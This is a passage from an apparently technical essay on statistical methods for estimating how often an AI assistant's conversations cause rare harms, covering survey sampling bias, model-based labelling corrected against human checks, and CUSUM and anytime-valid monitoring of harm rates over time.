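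inclusion probability of a question ≈ 1/(25 + *k*)

| Questions per 30 days | Chance that a given question brings up a survey | Surveys per 30 days, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.3% | 0.92 |

A user who asks 300 questions gets about three times as many surveys as one who asks 10, but each of their questions is only one-ninth as likely to trigger a survey. The ratings therefore over-represent heavy users relative to their share of users, but under-represent them relative to their share of questions.

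Suppose the assistant with a million conversations a day applies this rule to conversations. Half of them come from light users, who have 10 a month each, and half from heavy users, who have 300. If heavy users also ask riskier things, they might account for 800 of the day's 1,000 harmful conversations. The rule produces about 14,290 prompts a day for light users and 1,540 for heavy users. Even if everyone answers correctly, light users will report about 5.7 harmful conversations and heavy users about 2.5. Pooling the answers gives 8.2 in 15,830, or 0.05%, which is about half the true rate of 0.1%.

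The operator can correct this bias because its own rule causes it. It counts each light user's answer 35 times and each heavy user's answer 325 times, which on average recovers the 200 and 800 harmful conversations. If people's use is uneven, it can simulate the rule on its records to estimate each conversation's chance of being sampled. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 per 1,000, twice that of a simple random sample of the same size, because just 1,540 answers from heavy users represent half of all conversations.

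The rule also undersamples questions that come late in a burst of use. For a user who has just become eligible, the first question has a 4% chance of triggering a survey. The fiftieth question within the next 30 days has only a 0.5% chance, because an earlier one has probably triggered the survey already. If the assistant gets worse as people rely on it more, the unweighted ratings will understate the decline. Shortening the pause would reduce both problems, but operators pause because people who see too many prompts stop answering.

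Claude Code surveys users with the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Whoever manages the settings file can set the probability that the survey appears, from 0 to 1. *Telemetry / Misc*, an unofficial copy of the settings documentation, gives 0.05 as an example and specifies that the probability applies only when the survey is eligible to appear. If one company chooses 0.05 and another 0.5, an eligible session at the second is ten times as likely to show the survey. Anthropic could correct for unequal settings by weighting the ratings if it stored each setting beside the rating, but weighting cannot correct for companies that chose 0, because the sample contains no ratings from them.

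### Ratings that users volunteer

Unlike these prompts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let the user decide when to give feedback. Müller and Sedley warn that feedback forms open to everyone all the time attract people who have a problem at that moment. Google invites people at random, and the neutral wording of its invitations, "Help us improve", is meant to attract those who have no wish to complain or praise.

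Suppose users press thumbs-down in 2% of harmful conversations and 0.5% of the rest. The operator in the example will receive about 5,000 thumbs-downs a day, 20 of them from harmful conversations. If a redesign makes the button easier to find, the count could double even though the assistant's behaviour has not changed. The operator also cannot interpret conversations without a press, because those users may have been content or may never have noticed the button.

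Users who are prompted for a rating still choose whether to answer, so self-selection remains. But because the operator knows whom it asked, it can calculate a response rate and compare the users who answered with those who didn't, at least on what it has recorded about them.

One advantage of volunteered feedback is that it often comes with evidence. When a Claude Code user types /feedback, the software sends Anthropic a copy of the conversation, including code. The survey, which Anthropic calls "a simple product satisfaction metric", sends only the score. Anthropic may then ask separately to look at the transcript, and the user can choose yes, no, or "Don't ask again".

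### What a score leaves out

Satisfaction is a poor measure of a rare harm even when everyone who encounters the harm is dissatisfied. Kapa asks for a score from 1 to 5, with an optional comment. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, harmful conversations always get a 1, and the others average 4. The harm then lowers the overall average by 0.003. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 of them has a standard error of 0.01, more than three times as large, so the harm could disappear or double without a detectable change in the average. In practice, some users also rate harmful conversations highly, which makes the effect even smaller.

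The obvious remedy is to ask about the harm itself, which satisfaction surveys rarely do. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes a tool that lets companies survey their staff about Claude. Each person sees a given survey once, at a natural break in their work, so heavy users don't get extra chances to answer. The four default questions cover the most valuable thing people have done with Claude, the time it took, habits worth copying, and what would break without it. Administrators can add a question about harm, but they can also see each respondent's email address, so employees may not want to admit that they acted on bad advice.

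When a harm is rare, asking users about it directly creates a new problem, because mistaken reports can outnumber correct ones. Suppose 10,000 users answer the question "Did the assistant tell you anything dangerous?" and ten of them were told something dangerous. Six of the ten recognise it and say yes. Of the other 9,990 users, 1% say yes by mistake, out of annoyance or because of some lesser fault. The operator receives about 106 reports, six of them correct, and estimates the rate of harm at 1.06%, about ten times the true rate of 0.1%. An expert can correct reviewers' false alarms by rereading the flagged conversations, but can't correct users' mistakes this way if the operator has only their ratings.

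The operator can ask those 106 people for their transcripts, as Claude Code's survey does. If one in ten agrees, the operator gets about 11 transcripts, and there is slightly less than an even chance that they include any of the six real cases. Users in organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain data never see the request.

People hesitate to share conversations even when their privacy is well protected. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) offered adults in the United States a playful report on their past year of chatbot use in exchange for their chat history. Participants could delete anything before sharing it, software removed names and contact details, and the company whose model analysed the messages kept none of them. In about six weeks, 82 people completed the process, and some still worried that others would judge them. If embarrassment keeps people from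 sharing, the transcripts collected will under-represent harms that involve health, sex or money.

A model can classify the conversations instead. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combined a survey of more than 4,000 users with about 36 million automated classifications of over 3 million conversations, which no human read. An operator who links survey answers to classifications can look for the harm in the conversations of users who report it, but the results depend on the classifier's accuracy.

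None of these arrangements helps if the user didn't notice the harm. Christensen and colleagues point out that experience sampling yields only what a person is willing and able to report at that moment.

### Harm that has no single moment

The user with appendicitis would have given the assistant a good rating at the end of the conversation, because the advice seemed sensible and the user did not go to hospital until a day later. One argument for asking users is that they know what happened next, but this conflicts with the argument for asking them at once. An operator could ask twice, at the end of the conversation and again a week later, and accept that users will have forgotten some details by then. Christensen and colleagues regard immediate and later reports as measures of different things, neither more valid than the other. The later report is better for finding out whether people came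 to harm by following advice.

A second question doesn't help if the harm builds up gradually. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes the usual safety checks, but the student slowly comes to depend on the companion for decisions and comfort. If asked after any one of these conversations, the student would honestly report that all was well, and a reviewer who read only that conversation would agree.

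Surveys at fixed intervals, with the user as the unit, suit this kind of harm better. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) followed participants for five weeks with weekly questionnaires and an exit survey. The questions covered topics such as relying on AI for important decisions, becoming attached to it, and seeing less of friends and family. But the researchers asked and reminded participants in the AI groups to use their assigned assistant for 10 minutes a day in social and emotional situations. The answers describe people following this routine, who may differ a good deal from people who use an assistant as they please.

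Diaries interfere less with what people do and provide more of the context that logs lack. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), eight people kept a diary for four weeks. Soon after each time they used a chatbot for emotional support, they recorded which one they had used, why, and what happened. Eight people are enough to learn what harm from such use might look like, but far too few to estimate how common it is.

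Fang and colleagues looked for slow harm in their participants' chat histories and report that 73% showed signs of over-reliance on AI. That figure is not a prevalence estimate, because the participants had volunteered through social media and the team had a model produce three "red flags" for each of them, whether or not there was anything to worry about.

Even a sound weekly survey can't show that the assistant caused what users report, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more. Showing cause takes an experiment. In one from the work on ChatGPT, 981 people used differently configured versions for 28 days while researchers tracked outcomes such as loneliness and dependence. An experiment of this size can detect a change in the average user but reveals little about rare cases. If heightened emotional attachment affects 0.15% of users, as OpenAI estimates for a given week, a group of 981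 would include one or two cases.

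## Third view: automatic labels corrected by a human-checked sample

Reviewers and users can label only a small part of what an assistant does, while a model can label every conversation every day. The studies by Williams and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues already used models for labelling.

People who favour this approach think operators should have a model label every conversation and use human labels to measure how often the model is wrong. Most conversations are harmless and a model can recognise them as such, so having a person read one at random usually adds little. Labels on every conversation also let the operator compare languages, topics or versions of the assistant. A random sample of 10,000 conversations can't support such comparisons if only ten of them are harmful.

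Automatic labelling is also cheap. Dobi and colleagues report that a model at Pinterest costs about 95% less per label than human review and can label over a million items a day, although the company still labels only a sample.

The argument depends on correcting the model's errors, but Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that evaluators commonly report a model's raw labels without any correction or confidence interval.

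### Why a few false flags matter

Suppose the model catches 90% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). It then flags 900 of the day's 1,000 harmful conversations and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. More than half of its 1,899 flags are false, and the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate.

The same model would do well if the harm were more common.

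| True prevalence | Measured prevalence | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 92% |

At a prevalence of about 1%, the false flags and missed harms cancel out. Below that, false flags dominate because their number barely changes as the harm gets rarer, while missed harms can lower the estimate by at most 10% with this model. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their labelling instructions to minimise false positives first, subject to a minimum sensitivity.

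False flags also distort measured changes in harm. If the operator halves the harm, the measured figure falls by only 24%. If the harm stays the same but the model's false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, perhaps because the assistant has started giving more medical detail, the measured figure rises by 53%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An operator who knows both error rates can work backwards to the true prevalence. Call the true prevalence *θ*, the sensitivity *r* and the false positive rate *f*. The share of conversations that the model flags, *p*, consists of the harms it catches and the harmless conversations it wrongly flags:

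*p* = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*θ* = (*p* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

In the example, the formula gives (0.001899 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001, the true rate. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, uses the same formula under the name "adjusted count" to correct for the errors of a model that grades answers.

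The operator has to estimate *r* and *f* from conversations that people have also labelled, and a small error in *f* can greatly change the corrected prevalence. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 harmless conversations. On average they will find one false flag, but there is a 37% chance that they find none, in which case the corrected prevalence is 0.21%, further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. There is also a 26% chance that they find two or more, which makes the corrected prevalence negative. The interval around the corrected prevalence has to include this uncertainty. *AuAu* includes it by resampling the human-labelled answers along with the rest of the data.

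To save labels, an operator might measure the error rates once and reuse them for the next version of the assistant. That works only if the labelling model makes errors at the same rates on both versions. If its false positive rate is 0.15% on the new version and the operator still subtracts 0.1%, the corrected figure will be 0.16%, and the new version will seem to cause over 50% more harm than the old one even though the true rate is the same.

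Fiedler found that a grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades. He had models grade the answers of two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam questions with known solutions. He measured each grader's quality with Youden's *J*, which equals *r* − *f* and runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect grading. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Because the correction divides by *J*, a value of 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

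Fiedler recommends reporting *J*, and how much it differs between models, before trusting any corrected figure. For a rare harm, this is necessary but far from sufficient. Most of the flags from the model in the example are false, even though its *J* of 0.9 looks excellent.

### How Pinterest checks its model

Before Pinterest launches a measure for a new policy, it compares the model's prevalence figure with one based on human labels, with three reviewers voting on each item. The two figures must agree within a tolerance set for that policy. The model must also do well enough on a set of items labelled by policy experts. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team periodically retests the model on fresh expert labels.

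The daily checks use the same unequal sampling probabilities as the main sample. Otherwise, if the model makes more mistakes on risky or widely viewed items, error rates from a convenient set of test items would be wrong for the views that Pinterest measures.

Retesting matters because models differ in sensitivity. In one policy area, individual models ranged from 14 percentage points less sensitive than a single trained reviewer to 4 points more sensitive. Switching models could therefore look like a change in what users see.

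Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure internally. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. When false positives are very rare, the noise added by the correction can outweigh the bias it removes.

By this rule, the operator in the example has to correct the measured prevalence, because the false positive rate is more than half of it. To skip the correction, the operator would need a false positive rate of at most 0.01%. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30,000 harmless conversations with no false flags.

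### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method corrects the average directly, without estimating *r* and *f* separately. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it for scientists who have a good predictive model but few measurements. The method requires no assumptions about how the model works or how accurate it is.

The operator first averages the model's labels over the whole log. In the example this gives 1,899 flags in a million. It then draws a random sample for people to check and, for each checked conversation, subtracts the model's label from the human one. The difference is 0 if they agree, −1 for a false flag and +1 for a missed harm. Finally, it divides each difference by the conversation's inclusion probability and adds the total to the model's count:

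estimated prevalence = (1/*N*) × [Σ *ŷᵢ* + Σ (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)/*πᵢ*]

Here *ŷᵢ* is the model's label for conversation *i*, *yᵢ* is the human label, and *πᵢ* is the probability that a human checks that conversation. The first sum covers all *N* conversations, and the second covers only the checked ones.

Suppose reviewers have a 1 in 2 chance of checking each flagged conversation and a 1 in 100 chance of checking any other. On average, they will find about 500 of the 999 false flags and one missed harm. Each false flag they find counts as 2 and the missed harm counts as 100, so the corrected count averages 1,899 − 999 + 100 = 1,000, which is the true number.

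A bad model can't bias this estimate, because the human checks measure its errors, but it can waste the operator's time. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method isn't automatically more precise than ignoring the model and averaging the human labels. If the harm is rare, even a good model may not help much. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of each method for yes-or-no labels. For 10,000 human labels in the example, their formulas give the first four rows below, and the formula for stratified samples gives the last.

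| How the operator uses 10,000 human labels | Standard error, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the model | 0.32 |
| Random checks, Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.37 |
| Random checks, prediction-powered inference | 0.33 |
| Random checks, prediction-powered inference with tuned weight | 0.24 |
| Checks on all 1,899 flagged conversations and 8,101 others, prediction-powered inference | 0.11 |

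Two of the methods do slightly worse than using no model. The model makes 1,099 errors a day, more than the number of harms, so its errors are as hard to estimate from a random sample as the harm itself. The tuned version, PPI++, gives the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable. Here it counts each flag as about half a harm, which makes sense because about half the flags are correct.

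The large gain in precision comes from choosing which conversations to check. If people check every flagged conversation, the only remaining uncertainty is how many harms the model missed, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 80,000 simple random labels.

This last design is the same as the first view's stratified sampling. Checking all the flagged conversations and a random part of the rest, then adding up the weighted harms, gives exactly the same estimate. So for measuring one overall rate, the first and third views are closer than their supporters suggest. The third view mainly adds a better classifier to stratify by and a label for every conversation that nobody checks. To get a corrected rate for one language, the operator still needs enough human checks in that language.

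The guarantee also requires that the labels used to check the model were not used to improve it. Song and colleagues call breaking this rule double-dipping. If the operator rewrites the model's instructions until its output fits 10,000 human labels, then uses the same labels to estimate the model's errors, the errors will look rarer than they are and the interval will be too narrow. An operator that improves its instructions after every check, as Pinterest does, needs new human labels for the next estimate.

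The human-checked sample also cannot include conversations that a model may read but people may not. If the 400,000 conversations that users have withheld from reviewers are of this kind, the model can label them, but reviewers cannot check those labels for errors. The operator has to assume that the model's error rates on the other 600,000 conversations apply to these as well.

### One missed harm can move the whole estimate

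Suppose that, to save money, the operator checks only 1,000 of the 998,101 conversations that the model labelled harmless, but still checks all 1,899 that it flagged. Each of the 1,000 then represents 998 conversations.

The model has missed 100 harms. On nine days out of ten, none of them is among the 1,000 cases the reviewers check, and the estimate is 900. On most of the remaining days, the reviewers find one, and the estimate jumps to 1,898. The estimate is right on average over many days but wrong on almost every individual day, and someone watching the daily figure would see it double overnight without any change in the actual harm.

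Days when reviewers find no missed harms are more misleading than the jumps. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero. Resampling the data, a common way to get an interval without a formula, doesn't help, because a sample without missed harms can't produce any. The rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit: no misses in 1,000 checks is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000, or about 3,000 missed harms.

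Pinterest has the same problem with heavily weighted violations. Its system identifies days when a few of them dominate the estimate. When an alert goes off, the team has the model relabel the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real. This process catches false jumps but can't detect days when the sample missed violations.

The more reliable fix is to check more of the conversations the model passed, and to give those with borderline scores a higher chance of being checked than those with clear-cut scores. With 8,101 such checks, as in the table, one missed harm adds only 123 to the estimate.

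The same weights multiply reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly call 1 in 1,000 of those 8,101 conversations harmful, they will add about eight false harms to the sample and nearly 1,000 to the estimate, doubling it. A second reading by an expert would catch these mistakes, but not the harms that both the reviewer and the model overlook. Epping and colleagues warn that bias in human labels can carry over into later stages of an AI system's development. A model trained on the labels of people who overlook some kind of harm may overlook it too, and its labels will then match the reviewers' labels in the check.

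### Choosing checks as the results come in

So far, the operator has decided in advance how likely each conversation is to be checked. In practice, the operator learns from earlier checks. If reviewers keep finding labelling errors in conversations about drug doses, it makes sense to check more of those, which is called adaptive auditing.

To estimate a rate, the operator has to draw each case for checking at random, with a known probability above zero that it sets before seeing the human label. That probability may depend on everything observed so far. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) studies auditors who instead look for failures wherever they expect to find them. Such an audit can show that a system fails on some sizeable group of inputs, sometimes after as few as 20 labels, but it can't give the average failure rate,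 because the auditor has sought out the hard cases.

A second problem with adaptive auditing, shared by ordinary dashboards, is that checking results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the operator looks once, at a time fixed in advance. If the operator looks after every batch of labels and stops when the interval excludes the target, each look adds another chance of error. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Zhou and colleagues note that with endless looks, a false alarm becomes certain.

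Statisticians solve this by treating a test as a series of bets. Suppose the operator suspects that the prevalence is 0.2% and wants to test the claim that it is 0.1%. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each harmful label doubles the stake, and each clean label reduces it by about 0.1%. If the claim is true, these bets are fair, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The operator can therefore check the stake after every label and reject the claim if it reaches 20. If the true rate is 0.2%, this typically takes about 7,700 random labels.

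Running such a test for every possible prevalence and keeping the values not yet rejected gives an interval that remains valid no matter how often anyone checks the results. Statisticians call the resulting series of intervals a confidence sequence.

### The Chatbot Arena test

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines all of these ideas. One or more models label each item as it arrives. The method then uses the human labels collected so far to predict the label a person would give and how uncertain that prediction is. Following Neyman's rule, it makes the chance of a human check proportional to this uncertainty, but it updates the chances as labels come in instead of setting them in advance. It also adjusts the chances to fit the budget and keeps each one at or above a fixed minimum.

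The uncertainty that matters in choosing items for human checking is about what label a person would give. In simulations, choosing items on which the models were undecided worked about as well as choosing at random, and choosing items on which the models disagreed with one another worked markedly worse. The learned rule needed about 10% fewer human labels than random checks. The intervals remained valid even when all the models shared the same bias, because their validity comes from the random checks, not the models.

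The team then tested the method on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two chatbots and pick the better one. They estimated how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro picks the same answer as a person, which it does about 62% of the time. Three cheaper models supplied the automatic labels. The team's method needed about 870 human labels for an interval of width 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. For a width of 0.07, the team's method needed about 1,970, and no competing method reached that width within the budget of roughly 2,000.

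These results measure agreement, which is common, so they provide little evidence about rare harms. An interval 7 percentage points wide is useful for estimating a rate near 62% but useless for one near 0.1%. The team's closest measure of a harm was the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines, which was 55%.

The method would also be slow to start, because it picks items at random until it has 30 human labels to learn from. If the harm occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations, there is a 97% chance that none of the 30 will contain it. With no variation in the labels, the method would then give almost every conversation the minimum chance of being selected for human review. The interval would still be valid, but the adaptive part would help little until reviewers had found some harms. The operator could avoid this by starting with a sample that favours flagged conversations.

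Being able to look at the figure at any time also requires a wider interval. In the simulations, the interval that stayed valid throughout was about 1.6 times as wide as one calculated once at the end from a similar number of labels. The extra width is worth accepting if the operator actually watches the figure and acts on it, but not for a quarterly report.

The operator also can't phase out the human checks once the model has proved accurate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which ranks models by human preference, proves that if the chance of asking people about a pair of models shrinks towards zero, precision can't improve at the usual rate as data accumulate, even with a model judge. The proof assumes that the available information doesn't fully predict people's answers. That is true of most harms, given how often clinicians disagree about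 replies on mental health.

### When a requested label does not arrive

All these guarantees assume that a person labels every conversation the operator selects for a check. In the method of Gao and colleagues, the software decides at random whether to request a human label, and the mathematics assumes that every requested label is received. Chen and colleagues assume that labels are missing completely at random, as do Song and colleagues in their basic method.

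Suppose reviewers receive all 1,899 flagged conversations and label every false flag, but skip a third of the 900 real harms. That leaves 600 conversations labelled harmful and 999 labelled harmless. If the operator assumes that the skipped conversations resemble the rest, it will conclude that 38% of the flags are real instead of 47%, and its estimate of all harmful conversations will fall from 1,000 to about 810. Flagging more conversations or using a better model won't supply the missing labels.

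An operator that pays reviewers can reassign skipped conversations until someone labels them, but it can't do that with users. Some harms, such as the missed appendicitis, don't show up in the log, so only the user can supply the label that corrects the model, and most users don't answer.

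## How often to sample, and when

Whoever supplies the labels, the operator has to decide how often and when to ask for them. NIST's March 2026 report recommends no schedule. Rao and colleagues record workshop participants asking what the right cadence is, whether time or events should set it, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Published experience doesn't settle the question either. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry sources, finds that most of the sources on generative AI make claims about production use without evaluating them.

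### After a release, every quarter or every day

Sampling after each change of model collects labels when a large change in behaviour is most likely. Williams and colleagues compared how much rates of misbehaviour varied between successive models with how much they varied while one model was in use. The behaviours that varied most did so more between models. But the median variation was larger within one model's deployment, so an operator who sampled only after releases would miss much of the variation. Part of the variation within a deployment probably came from OpenAI's edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. An operator can also sample after such edits.

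Other changes happen without the operator's knowledge. New dosing guidance can make a previously correct answer wrong even if the model and the questions stay the same. A company that builds its product on another firm's model may also learn of an update late. *GardenBench* (2026), a small daily test of language models, showed a slight drop in the performance of GPT-5.6 Sol between 26 and 27 July, and OpenAI announced changes to the model on 29 July. The drop could be a coincidence, but only someone measuring every day could have noticed it.

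Periodic studies cost less and allow more careful labelling. A quarterly study can use specialists and have each conversation read several times, and it is enough if the operator only needs a figure for a quarterly report. Pinterest's human reviewers used to measure prevalence monthly or quarterly, and Dobi and colleagues report that labels took days to weeks. However, a change can go unnoticed until the next study. If the harm in the example doubles the day after a quarterly study, the assistant will have about 90,000 extra harmful conversations before the next one.

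The operator can combine these schedules by labelling a small sample every day and a larger one after each release, as long as it weights the labels so that the weeks after a release don't count too heavily in the average.

### Labels needed to measure a level

The number of labels the operator needs depends on whether it wants to estimate the level of harm or detect a change in it. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, a random sample of about 3,000 labelled conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful one, by the rule of three. Finding only one would still leave the level very uncertain, because one harmful conversation in 3,000 is compatible with any prevalence from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540.

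To estimate a prevalence *p* to within a fraction *r* of its value, with 95% confidence, the operator needs about

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*)/(*p* × *r*²)

random labels. For *p* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.25, that is 3.84 × 0.999/(0.001 × 0.0625), or about 61,000.

| Aim, at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 | Random labels | Time at 1,000 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding one harmful conversation | 3,000 | 3 days |
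| Estimate within 50% | 15,000 | 15 days |
| Estimate within 25% | 61,000 | 2 months |
| Estimate within 10% | 384,000 | over a year |

The precision of an estimated harm rate depends almost entirely on how many harmful conversations the sample contains. An estimate within 25% takes about 61 of them, so a harm one-tenth as common needs ten times as many labels. With the classifier and best split described earlier, stratified sampling would need about 17,000 labels to match the precision of 61,000 without stratification.

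The operator should spread these labels over the whole period it wants to describe. If a study draws all its conversations on one Monday, its results describe only that day. One of the better reasons to sample daily is that the samples can be combined into a figure for a week or a quarter.

### Labels needed to notice a change

Suppose the rate of harmful conversations rises from 1 to 3 per 1,000, which adds 2,000 a day. The operator can afford 7,000 labels a week and gets them on the day it requests them.

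It could label all 7,000 every Monday. It would normally find about seven harmful conversations, and about 21 after the rise. If it raises an alarm at 15 or more, it will average one false alarm every 3.4 years, and each study will have a 93% chance of catching the rise. Because the rise may start on any day of the week, the alarm will come, on average, around the fifth day of the rise.

The operator could instead label 1,000 conversations a day, and expect one harmful conversation on a normal day and three after the rise. If it treats each day separately and raises an alarm at four or more, the chance of a false alarm on any one day is only 1.9%, but with a test every day it can expect about seven false alarms a year. An alarm at six or more makes false alarms rare, but the rise then takes 12 days to detect on average, because the operator ignores a run of days with three, four or five harmful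 conversations.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive days. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on groups of interacting AI agents, gives the standard formula, which in simpler notation is

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *xₜ* − *k*)

Here *xₜ* is the number of harmful conversations found on day *t*, and *k* is the normal daily number plus a margin. With *k* = 2, a day with three harmful conversations raises the sum by one, and a day with one lowers it by one unless the sum is already zero. The operator raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, here 5. If reviewers find 1, 3, 2, 4, 2 and 4 harmful conversations on six successive days, the sum goes 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, and the operator raises the alarm on the sixth day, even though no single day's count stood out.

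| Design, with 7,000 labels a week | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the rate rises to 3 per 1,000 | Average delay if it rises to 10 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 on Mondays, alarm at 15 | 3.4 years | 4.5 days | 4.0 days |
| 1,000 a day, each day separately, alarm at 6 | 4.6 years | 11.9 days | 1.1 days |
| 1,000 a day, CUSUM, alarm at a sum of 5 | 5.2 years | 5.4 days | 1.1 days |

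The Monday study detects the smaller rise about a day sooner on average than the daily CUSUM, because it has all 7,000 labels at once. Daily sampling detects the larger rise much sooner, and it catches short-lived faults more reliably. If the rate jumps to 10 per 1,000 for three days and then returns to normal, the CUSUM almost certainly catches it, while the Monday study has a 57% chance of missing it.

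Raising the CUSUM threshold from 5 to 6 would cut false alarms by more than two thirds, to about one every 18 years, and add about a day to the detection delay. This is a good tradeoff. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* confirms that delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, considers CUSUM charts effective for detecting subtle, gradual changes. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), a CUSUM detected lasting drops in performance after a short average delay, with only a few false alarms.

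A threshold that suits one population may not suit another. *KAISEN* (2026) tested three thresholds for drift alarms on models that predict clinical risk, in 48 runs across three cohorts. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The paper therefore recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance and setting the threshold on data from the population in question, rather than using a default.

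The figures in the table above are a best case for the same reason, since they assume that only the luck of the draw moves the count from day to day. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that daily movement often came from borderline labelling decisions and shifts in topic instead, which more labels can't fix. Pinterest smooths its figures over seven days and raises an alert when the weekly average moves by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect. If the daily errors are independent, that change, as a share of the usual prevalence, is about

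0.76 × (half-width of the daily 95% interval)/(usual prevalence)

for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. With 10,000 random labels a day and a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the result is 47%. But topics and labelling habits often carry over from one day to the next. If the correlation between one day's estimate and the next is 0.5, and halves with each further day, the variance of a weekly average is 2.4 times what the formula assumes. Pinterest therefore checks the formula against its own history.

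Pinterest's published examples use 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day to detect changes of 5% to 6.5%. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, simple random sampling would need about 620,000 labels a day to detect a change of 6%. Pinterest must be measuring more common violations, gaining a great deal from its risk scores, or both, so operators looking for rarer harms shouldn't expect the same sensitivity.

### Limiting false alarms for good

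A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, and the threshold only determines how long that takes on average. Other methods, like the betting test described earlier, limit the chance of *ever* raising one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines such a limit with prediction-powered inference. Its method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since launch exceeds an upper bound on the rate before launch by more than a tolerance. In tests that included language models, it gave earlier warning than monitoring with true labels alone.

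An average since launch responds slowly to a late change. Suppose the tolerance is 1 per 1,000, and the rate rises from 1 to 3 per 1,000 after 100 good days. The average won't reach 2 per 1,000 for another 100 days, so even an operator who labelled every conversation would get no alarm before then. A CUSUM avoids this problem because it returns to zero during good periods. Restarting the average at each release would help with changes caused by a release, but not with other changes.

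Medicine has a similar debate. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They describe current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, and propose replacing them with statistical tests that have stated error rates. Some of these tests look for a change in the data, for instance in the mix of patients. If they find one, a further test asks whether performance has dropped by more than a margin chosen in advance:

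*M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*

*M*₀ is performance before release, *M*₁ is performance now, and *τ* is the largest drop the operator will accept. For the assistant, *M* could be the share of conversations without the harm. If *τ* were 0.001, the operator would accept at most a doubling of the harm rate.

This suggests one answer to the question at the NIST workshops: to continuously run a test that needs no labels, such as comparing incoming questions with earlier ones, and to pay for labelling when it detects a change. But this comparison will miss cases where new guidance changes the right answer while the questions stay the same. Dolin and colleagues include a test for such cases, but it needs labels, and they list the scarcity of labels as an open problem.

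They leave language models out of the proposal and assume that cases within each period are independent, which a user's successive conversations are not. They also accept that nobody can minimise false alarms, delay and labelling costs at once while monitoring small groups in detail. They want operators to choose a compromise openly, which is sensible for chatbots too.

### Several ratings from one user

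An operator who wants 1,000 ratings can ask 1,000 users once or 200 users five times. The second option gives less information, because some people are generous raters and others are harsh, so a user's fifth rating partly repeats the first four. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

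Here *m* is the number of ratings per user, and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings from the same user. With five ratings per user and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so 1,000 ratings give about as much information as 455 ratings from separate users.

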